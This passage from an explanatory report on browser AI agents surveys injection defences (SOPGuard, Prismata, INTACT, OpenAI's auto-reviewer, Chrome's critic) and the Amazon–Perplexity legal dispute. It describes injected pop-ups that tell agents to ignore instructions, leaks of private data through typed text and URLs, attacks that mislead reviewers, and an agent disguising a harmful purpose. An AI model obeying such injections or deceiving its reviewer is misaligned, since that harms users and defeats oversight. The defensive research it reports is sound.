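Agents also leaked data without an attack. The researchers embedded a private page in a frame on another site and asked the agent to summarise everything visible and write the summary in a text box. BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, copied the private data in every run. It leaked nothing when it visited the two pages separately, with no injection in either.

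To prevent these leaks, the team added a defence called SOPGuard to BrowserOS. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label giving the page's origin.
2. When the model derives something new, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard asks it which stored items it used. The result receives the labels of all those items.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
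4. If any label differs, SOPGuard stops the agent and asks the user to approve or refuse.

The second step is harder. SOPGuard could attach the label of every page in the agent's history to everything the model writes, but then almost any typing after a visit to a second site would set off a warning. Asking the model which origins it used is more precise. The researchers scored the model's answers by dividing the number of origins shared by the predicted and correct sets by the number that appeared in either. A perfect match scores 1, and naming one of two correct origins scores 0.5. GPT-5.4 and the older OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955 with 2 to 10 origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate, so the method may not work well with smaller, cheaper models.

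SOPGuard reduced the measured leak rate to zero. It caused no statistically significant loss of completed tasks on four benchmarks. With GPT-5.4, for example, the score on Mind2Web fell from 32.8 to 32.4 per cent. Each comparison had only five runs, so a small loss could have gone undetected. Tasks took 2 to 6 per cent longer, and the extra model calls cost money.

The zero excludes transfers that the user approves, which the researchers don't count as violations. SOPGuard turns an automatic leak into an approval request, and the result doesn't measure how many harmful requests people would refuse. An attacker can also try to deceive the model about which data it used in the second step. When the researchers optimised attacks to do this, leaks rose slightly, but the attacks took many more attempts.

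In the booking at Lina's, if the user gives a telephone number in the request, it has no website label, so the agent can type it freely. If the agent finds the number in the user's email, SOPGuard blocks it at the booking form, even though the user wants the transfer. A user who is watching can approve the transfer at once, but if the agent is working in the background, the booking waits for approval.

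SOPGuard also checks only text that the agent writes into a page, and only when the text comes from another origin. It doesn't stop the agent from clicking "Delete", or from copying a shopper's address from a shop's account page into a public review on the same shop.

### Hiding content and disabling buttons

Prismata, which Villa, Tan and their co-authors published in July 2026, addresses attacks within a single site. It removes content that the task doesn't require and disables the buttons an attacker would need. Suppose the malicious review in the bow-tie example told the agent to reset the shopper's password. Buying a tie doesn't require the account settings, so Prismata disables them before the agent sees the page.

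Prismata has to read the page to decide what is safe, but the page may contain an attack. It limits this exposure by examining only a small part of the page at a time. Every button sits inside a chain of containers that runs back to the top of the page's structure. To judge a button, Prismata gives a model only the user's task, the button's own text and that chain. An attack hidden in a review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision because the model never receives it.

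If a stranger's text lies inside the chain, Prismata relies on its reading order. It starts at the top and labels each container before revealing what is inside. A heading such as "Reviews" indicates that strangers wrote the text below, so Prismata labels everything in that section as untrusted. No text further down can raise the level of trust. This rule adapts a security model that Biba published in 1977.

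Another model sees only the user's request and decides which kinds of content the task needs. For the bow tie, the agent needs the reviews, so Prismata lets it read them but not reply. Ordinary code enforces these decisions by removing unnecessary content and rejecting any click on a disabled element, even if an injection caused the agent to attempt it.

The researchers examined 90,408 pieces of third-party or user-written content to see whether real pages suit this method. Only 1.2 per cent contained a button, link or other control. In 94 cases, about 0.1 per cent of the total, no heading or similar cue came first. Seventy-nine of those were ordinary links, which should not change anything on a well-built site, leaving 15 cases of real concern.

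The attack tests used three kinds of pop-up in WebArena, with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent.

| Attack | Success without Prismata | Success with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% |
| Announces that the task is finished | 92.5% | 0% |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100% | 0% |

Under attack, the agent completed 4.5 per cent of users' tasks without Prismata and 23.0 per cent with it. When there was no attack, Prismata reduced completion from 29.9 to 26.6 per cent, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent would otherwise have finished. Over-cautious labels are a likely cause. On 20 pages that a human expert labelled, the most precise of the models tested let through few elements that the expert would have blocked, but it removed about 17 per cent of those the expert would have kept.

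Prismata also needs many more model calls. Across 20 tasks, the cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even after the system reused earlier decisions. The combined duration of the calls rose from about 1,650 to 4,130 seconds, although some calls can run at the same time.

Prismata's defence covers only text, so an attack hidden in a picture could still reach an agent that uses screenshots. It also doesn't address review fraud. Some tasks, such as answering messages, require the agent to act on strangers' content, so Prismata can remove little of it.

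Iqbal's INTACT defence, from October 2026, goes further than Prismata by recording which script created or changed each part of a page, rather than inferring who wrote it from the page's structure. This matters because an advertiser's script can write directly into a shop's page, and the browser then treats the text as the shop's own. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard records missed 58.7 per cent of the elements that third parties had created or altered.

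INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, so text in an advertisement can affect what the agent does with that advertisement, but not with the checkout button. When Iqbal told the model to obey injections, 12.8 per cent of the attacks got through INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1 per cent for a planner that read the whole page. The attacks that got through INTACT's planning stage could at most produce a request for the user's consent.

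The safeguard would seldom interrupt ordinary work, since 979 of the 1,091 harmless tasks needed no such request. On 3.7 per cent of tasks, an AI judge found the conventional plan adequate and INTACT's plan inadequate. The study evaluated the plans without testing whether they would complete the tasks. Planning took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5, though Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel could reduce this to about 12.5. Someone who had left a task running overnight would probably never notice the delay, though a user watching the screen would find it tiresome.

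### Letting another model decide

An automated reviewer can answer some of the approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI introduced one for its programming agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, a second agent examines the proposed action, the user's intention and the likely consequences. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only who reviews the request, and the sandbox limits stay in force.

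Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- Codex completed 9,280 of them within the sandbox, without review.
- The reviewer examined the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7.
- After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

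Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. OpenAI also tested whether the reviewer would stop harmful actions, using invented cases. When an overeager agent tried to weaken security, send data somewhere unintended or do something irreversible, the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of the actions. It refused 99.3 per cent of actions prompted by injections, in tests that covered running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. That rate fell to 90.2 per cent when the tests also included deletions and tampering, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block.

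These rates look much better than those of Anthropic's human testers, who refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The tests used different actions, so they can't show how much better the reviewer is, but a model isn't subject to the lapses in concentration that people can have after 50 requests.

OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also checks only the actions that reach the edge of the sandbox, so it would miss harm done inside. An agent that was hiding its purpose could also make a harmful action sound innocent. Trębacz and colleagues therefore warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

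In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI uses auto-review to check important actions in connected tools and APIs, which let programs exchange instructions. The main aim is to prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. OpenAI's figures for Codex, its programming agent, don't transfer to browsing, because more than nine in ten of Codex's actions stayed in the sandbox, whereas nearly everything a browser agent does reaches a live website. Auto-review would have to check far more actions or first decide which clicks are consequential, and it could make mistakes in that decision too.

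### Chrome's reviewer and site limits

Google described a different kind of reviewer in December 2025, seven weeks before it launched auto browse. After the main model proposes an action, a second model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal. It receives information about the action but not the page's unfiltered content, so instructions injected into the page can't reach it directly. If it rejects the action, the main model tries another plan and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

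This protection leaves the critic with less context. It should detect that opening the user's email is unrelated to buying a T-shirt. It is less likely to detect that a planted review influenced which T-shirt the agent picked, since the user did ask for a T-shirt to be put in the basket. At Lina's, it could catch the change from 7.30 to 7.00 only if its description of the action included the time. Sandboxes and origin limits wouldn't catch that mistake, because booking a table for the wrong time breaks no security rule.

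Parker also described limits on the sites an agent can use during each task. The agent may read pages from origins on one list, and may read, click and type on pages from origins on a second list. Before Chrome adds a new origin, a separate model that doesn't see untrusted pages decides whether the origin is relevant. If an advertisement comes from an unrelated origin, Chrome doesn't pass it to the agent's model.

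Chrome also checks any web address the model writes and allows only those it already knows to be public. Otherwise, an agent hijacked by prompt injection could leak private data by putting it in an address and opening the page. Ordinary code makes this check, so text on a page can't override it.

The first version tracked only one of the design's two lists, the origins where the agent could act, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. Eight months later, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) presented the critic as part of auto browse and again described limiting agents to relevant sites, but it didn't mention the two lists or state that Chrome now enforces both. Iqbal describes Chrome as hiding unrelated frames from its agent, which suggests that at least part of the reading limit now works. Iqbal also points out that text an outside script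 writes into the main page still passes the check as the site's own.

The clearer changes since December are for businesses. Employers can apply their rules against data leaks to agents as well as staff, and an agent can't open or export data the employee isn't allowed to use. Chrome's history now marks pages an agent visited in the background, which helps with later review but doesn't prevent anything. Google has published no figures on how often the critic makes mistakes or how many legitimate tasks the limits on sites disrupt.

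### Giving the agent less to lose

The simplest protection is to keep accounts and money out of the agent's reach. It doesn't depend on recognising an attack, and it also limits the harm from ordinary mistakes.

Logged-out browsing prevents an agent from using the user's accounts. In Brave's attack on Comet, the agent read a login code in the user's Gmail, so the attack would have failed if the browser hadn't been signed in to Gmail. But a logged-out agent can still leak whatever the user puts in the request. If it were booking a table at Lina's, a malicious page could obtain the name, telephone number and card details needed for the booking. Logged-out browsing also rules out tasks that need the user's account, such as checking an order or answering a message.

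As a compromise, the user can give the agent a separate browser profile and sign in only to the accounts it needs, so an attack can't reach the others. This protection depends on the user's habits, because each new sign-in widens the agent's access until the user signs out. Chrome asks the user before its agent signs in with a saved password, and it doesn't show the password to the model. That check protects accounts the user is signed out of, but not sessions that are already open.

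A site allowlist, a list of the only websites an agent may visit, also limits which sites an attack can reach. Claude for Chrome's 2025 pilot let users grant or withdraw access to particular sites, according to *From Piloting Claude for Chrome*. An allowlist containing only Reddit would have kept Brave's attack from reaching Gmail, but it wouldn't stop an agent from posting something harmful on Reddit. Allowlists can also block legitimate steps. If the user allowed only Lina's website, the agent couldn't use the booking form, which is on another company's site.

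Spending limits can cap a loss that the other safeguards fail to prevent. The "spend controls" that OpenAI offers employers limit how much staff use ChatGPT Work, not what an agent can buy. A budget written into a request works only if the model follows it. A prepaid card with $50 on it is safer because the bank refuses a larger payment whatever the agent does, though the agent could still make a wrong purchase for $40.

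None of these studies measured how many tasks fail because of logged-out browsing, separate profiles, allowlists or spending limits. These protections clearly limit some tasks more than others. An agent can compare public hotel prices without an account, but to sort an inbox it needs full access to an email account, which often holds the codes for resetting other accounts.

### Which safeguards suit which design

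Safeguards that rely on the user's answer to a question work best when the user is present, but those that block an action, hide content or cap a loss can also work when the user is away.

| Safeguard | Visible execution | Background execution |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Useful | Essential, since nobody can step in |
| Page classifiers | Suitable, because the user can dismiss false alarms | Suitable only with few false alarms |
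| SOPGuard | Well suited, because the user can approve wanted transfers at once | Safe if it refuses by default, but tasks may stall |
| Prismata | Suitable, with some delay | Well suited, because it acts without asking |
| INTACT | Too slow in its tested form | Well suited, with occasional requests for consent |
| Automated reviewer | A useful second check | Well suited, because it can answer routine requests |
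| Logged-out browsing or a separate profile | Suitable, and the user can sign in when necessary | Well suited if the user sets up the accounts beforehand |
| Site allowlist | Inconvenient for open-ended browsing | Well suited to recurring tasks on known sites |
| Spending limit | Useful | Essential for any task that can pay |

Recurring background tasks can run under the tightest limits because their needs are predictable. An agent that checks the same two dashboards every morning can have a profile signed in only to those sites, an allowlist of two addresses and no means of payment. Planning a holiday, by contrast, requires dozens of unfamiliar sites that the user can't list in advance. It makes more sense for the agent to do that research in the background without logging in, then work in view when it needs an account or a card.

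## May a website refuse an agent, and who answers for what it does?

A US website can forbid agents in its terms of use and try to block them. But it probably can't use anti-hacking law against the developer of an agent that works in the user's own browser. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached that view in August 2026, when it ruled for Perplexity against Amazon. The ruling covers one product and one kind of claim, and developers of cloud browsers can rely on it less. The court did not decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. In practice, the user usually bears the loss first.

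### From a warning to a lawsuit

Amazon and Perplexity's dispute began before Comet's release. In November 2024, a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the shop until the companies reached terms. In August 2025, weeks after Comet's release, Amazon found Comet's agent working in customers' accounts.

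Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, a short text that names the software. Perplexity chose not to use one that showed when a customer had activated the agent. Amazon alleges that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome.

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's account of the next few weeks, in which a Perplexity executive told Amazon that Comet was not "agentic". Amazon says it put up a technical barrier on 19 August to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

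In a letter dated 31 October 2025, Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them, and gave the company until 5 pm the following Monday. Perplexity called the threat "bullying" in a blog post, and Amazon sued on 4 November. Amazon argued in its complaint, as quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), that a trespass involving "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful.

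Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is being argued. Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on 9 March 2026, though she had indicated the question was close. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it during Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

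On 4 August, three appeals judges cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney's court. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

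### Why the court treated the user as the visitor

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorisation, obtained information as a result, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The appeals court stopped at the first requirement. Judge Smith reasoned in four steps:

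1. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. That means a person or a company, and Comet's assistant is a tool.
2. To access a computer is to enter the system itself, a definition taken from an earlier Supreme Court case, *Van Buren v. United States*.
3. Comet requests Amazon's pages from the user's own machine, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.
4. The user is therefore the one who enters Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

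The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, even when one company uses it to sue another. Smith noted that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access, and doubted that Congress had intended this. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason, although that law may define access more broadly.

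An injunction also requires evidence of harm that money can't easily repair, and the judges found Amazon's evidence weak. Amazon argued that the agent might miss the best price or delivery option, but the judges considered this too abstract. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

### Amazon's best argument

Amazon's strongest precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power ran a site that combined people's social media contacts, and it had promotional messages sent on Facebook with its users' permission. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power liable under the CFAA and warned that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse once a site has revoked permission. Amazon had also told Perplexity to stop, and according to Amazon, Perplexity also evaded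 a block.

Amazon also argued that Perplexity is in control, doing the shopping while the user's laptop just passes messages along. A Comet user may type only "buy more printer paper", and Perplexity's servers then work out how to navigate the shop. Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper".

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested a similar analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity enters. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Perplexity instead compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in an address at the checkout without Apple itself entering the shop.

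Smith replied that the judges in *Power Ventures* had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only whether it had permission. This is a fair reading, but it shows only that the precedent doesn't decide the case against Perplexity, not that Perplexity should win. The argument that Perplexity controls the assistant is harder to dismiss, because the assistant's model chooses most of the steps. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, complained that the judges in Perplexity's case had not credited evidence of this control, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court's better ground is probably lenity, because if both views of who controls the assistant are plausible, the reach of a criminal law should not depend on which one a judge prefers.

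### What the ruling left open

The judges ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, not on the final outcome. They limited their holding to the evidence before them and said that, on other facts, Perplexity might control the assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

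Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The law firm Ropes & Gray points to hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit found that collecting public data was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with hiQ accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

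A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, which may make Amazon's case against Perplexity harder than LinkedIn's against hiQ. Amazon's customers have accepted its Conditions of Use, but Amazon would have to show that Perplexity accepted them too, perhaps through the accounts Perplexity managed in 2024, or that Perplexity wrongly led customers to break them.

If the user is the visitor, Amazon might also pursue the user. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this possibility in comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). He notes that people can't research every site's terms before they visit, but Amazon had stated very clearly that it didn't want these agents. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats. As he understands it, the brokers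 operated the software themselves, so Amazon might still win on other grounds.

Amazon changed its approach after the court refused to rehear the case. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, and Amazon can prove it, the third step of the court's reasoning would be in doubt.

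### Agents in the cloud and agents left alone

With a cloud browser, the provider's computers request the website's pages, so it lacks the feature that helped Perplexity most, which was sending requests through the customer's computer. The law firm Cooley warns that agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay carry greater legal risk. Ropes & Gray also thinks direct contact between a developer's system and a website could change the result. Neither firm discusses ChatGPT's cloud browser, but it seems to be the kind of agent they describe.

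But location might not be decisive. Goldman compares the Amazon case with *Cablevision*, a copyright case about a video recorder run as a remote service. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. A judge could say the same of someone who tells a cloud browser to buy a particular kettle, though a copyright ruling doesn't determine what the CFAA means.

Even if the agent's provider counts as the visitor, the website must prove that the visit was unauthorised. Because of the hiQ decision, an agent that compares public prices without signing in should face less legal risk than one signed in to a customer's account.

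How much the user directs the agent also matters. Smith described Comet's assistant as dependent on the user's direction, and Ropes & Gray suggests that the analysis may change as agents act with less direction. Suppose a user tells an agent to reorder coffee whenever it is cheap, and two months later the agent buys some at 3 am from a shop the user has never heard of. It would be harder to call the user the visitor to that shop's website, but that wouldn't necessarily make the developer the visitor, since the user set up the task.

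The table applies these points to four cases. Only the first reflects a court's decision.

| Case | Computer that contacts the shop | Likely position under the CFAA | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet shopping at a user's request | The user's | The user is the visitor | Ninth Circuit, preliminary ruling |
| A local agent working alone for hours | The user's | Probably the same, but less certain | Inference from the ruling |
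| A cloud browser doing one specific errand | The provider's | Greater risk for the provider | Cooley and Ropes & Gray |
| A cloud agent choosing sites on a recurring task | The provider's | Probably the greatest risk | Inference from both firms' advice |

The court's reasoning does not depend on whether the user is watching. A user who starts Comet and leaves the room has given the same instruction, through the same computer, as one who follows every click.

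### Identification and blocking

A website can ask agents to identify themselves. Amazon's Conditions of Use require it, and Kaba argued that a shop needs this information to monitor agents and restrict harmful ones. Any program can copy Chrome's user-agent string, but a cryptographic signature is much harder to forge. OpenAI began attaching one to ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. But a website can easily block an agent that identifies itself, which gives developers a reason not to identify theirs.

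Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists automated visitors by name and the pages they should avoid. By November 2025, Amazon had added two OpenAI programs to its file: ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information for answers, and a search crawler. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that such rules aren't legally binding, so a program can ignore them. They also can't exclude a program that has no name to list. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) gives this as one reason Amazon invoked its Conditions of Use against Muse, an assistant Meta launched in September 2026.

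Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking the Conditions of Use. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which it keeps in secure storage. Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

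Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It sells advertising to the people who browse its shop, and an agent can skip the ads. Scot Wingo, who runs a company that prepares retailers for AI shopping, said in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) that Amazon doesn't want to be "the back end of the internet". Its security concerns also have a basis, since attacks on Comet are well documented.

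Blocking may spread, since TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well. Amazon's experience with Comet suggests that a determined developer may soon get around a block. An agent in the user's own browser is especially hard to distinguish from the user, because both use the same computer and logged-in session.

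### Offering agents a proper entrance

A site that wants agents to use it can offer them functions to call, which suit them better than buttons designed for people. WebMCP, a proposed web standard developed by engineers at Google and Microsoft, lets a page list these functions, each with a name, a description and a fixed set of inputs.

The company that runs Lina's booking form could offer a function called "find tables" that takes a date, a time and a party size. The agent would send 18 December, 7.30 and four, and get back two free times, 7.00 and 8.15. It would no longer need to find a dropdown menu in a screenshot or guess whether a click had worked. It would still have to decide whether to ask the user about the different time.

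The functions run inside an open web page, so they can use the visitor's existing session, and the user can watch the page change. The security problem remains, because the site writes the functions' descriptions and a hostile site could put instructions in them. The site also decides which functions to offer, so a shop could let agents search its products and leave out the function for buying them.

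WebMCP is much less established than blocking. Google opened an early preview to developers in Chrome in February 2026, and a site has to build the functions before an agent can use them. Google's shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, also gives agents a way to use a site, but only for purchases. Bishop (2026) observed in *Amazon’s fight with Meta* that the companies' dispute raised the question of whether the largest platforms will agree on common rules.

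### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Suppose an agent uses the user's account and card to order a $900 camera instead of the $600 model the user wanted. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't reject a contract solely because software took part in making it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. A user who told the agent to buy a camera and gave it access to the account would probably struggle to deny that the order was attributable to them.

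The simplest remedy is to return the camera, which is easier when the agent uses the customer's own account. Kaba complained that customers of Buy with Pro could have trouble returning goods, because Perplexity managed the accounts that the orders belonged to. A customer can't undo a restaurant's no-show fee or a non-refundable flight this way.

The card company may not help either. US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card use to $50, but a purchase by an agent that the user sent shopping may not count as unauthorised. The user would have a better argument if a malicious page had made the agent buy something unrelated to the task.

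Developers' terms leave much of the remaining loss with the user. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use generally limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, even if OpenAI was at fault for the whole $900. Consumer protection law in some places overrides such limits. Writing as Perplexity's opponent, Kaba said in the letter that the terms customers had accepted disclaimed the company's responsibility for data security while giving it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details.

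These terms don't bind a shop or a stranger that the agent harms, because neither agreed to them. Either could sue the developer in tort, but the Ninth Circuit left open whether the developer would be liable. The software trade group told the court that its ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. Some of that uncertainty existed before the ruling, since the judges found almost no earlier cases on responsibility for AI agents.

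A record of what the user approved could matter in any of these disputes. If the user approved a request that showed the $900 camera, the developer can argue that the user chose it. If the request showed the $600 model and the software bought the $900 one, the user has much stronger evidence that the developer was at fault.
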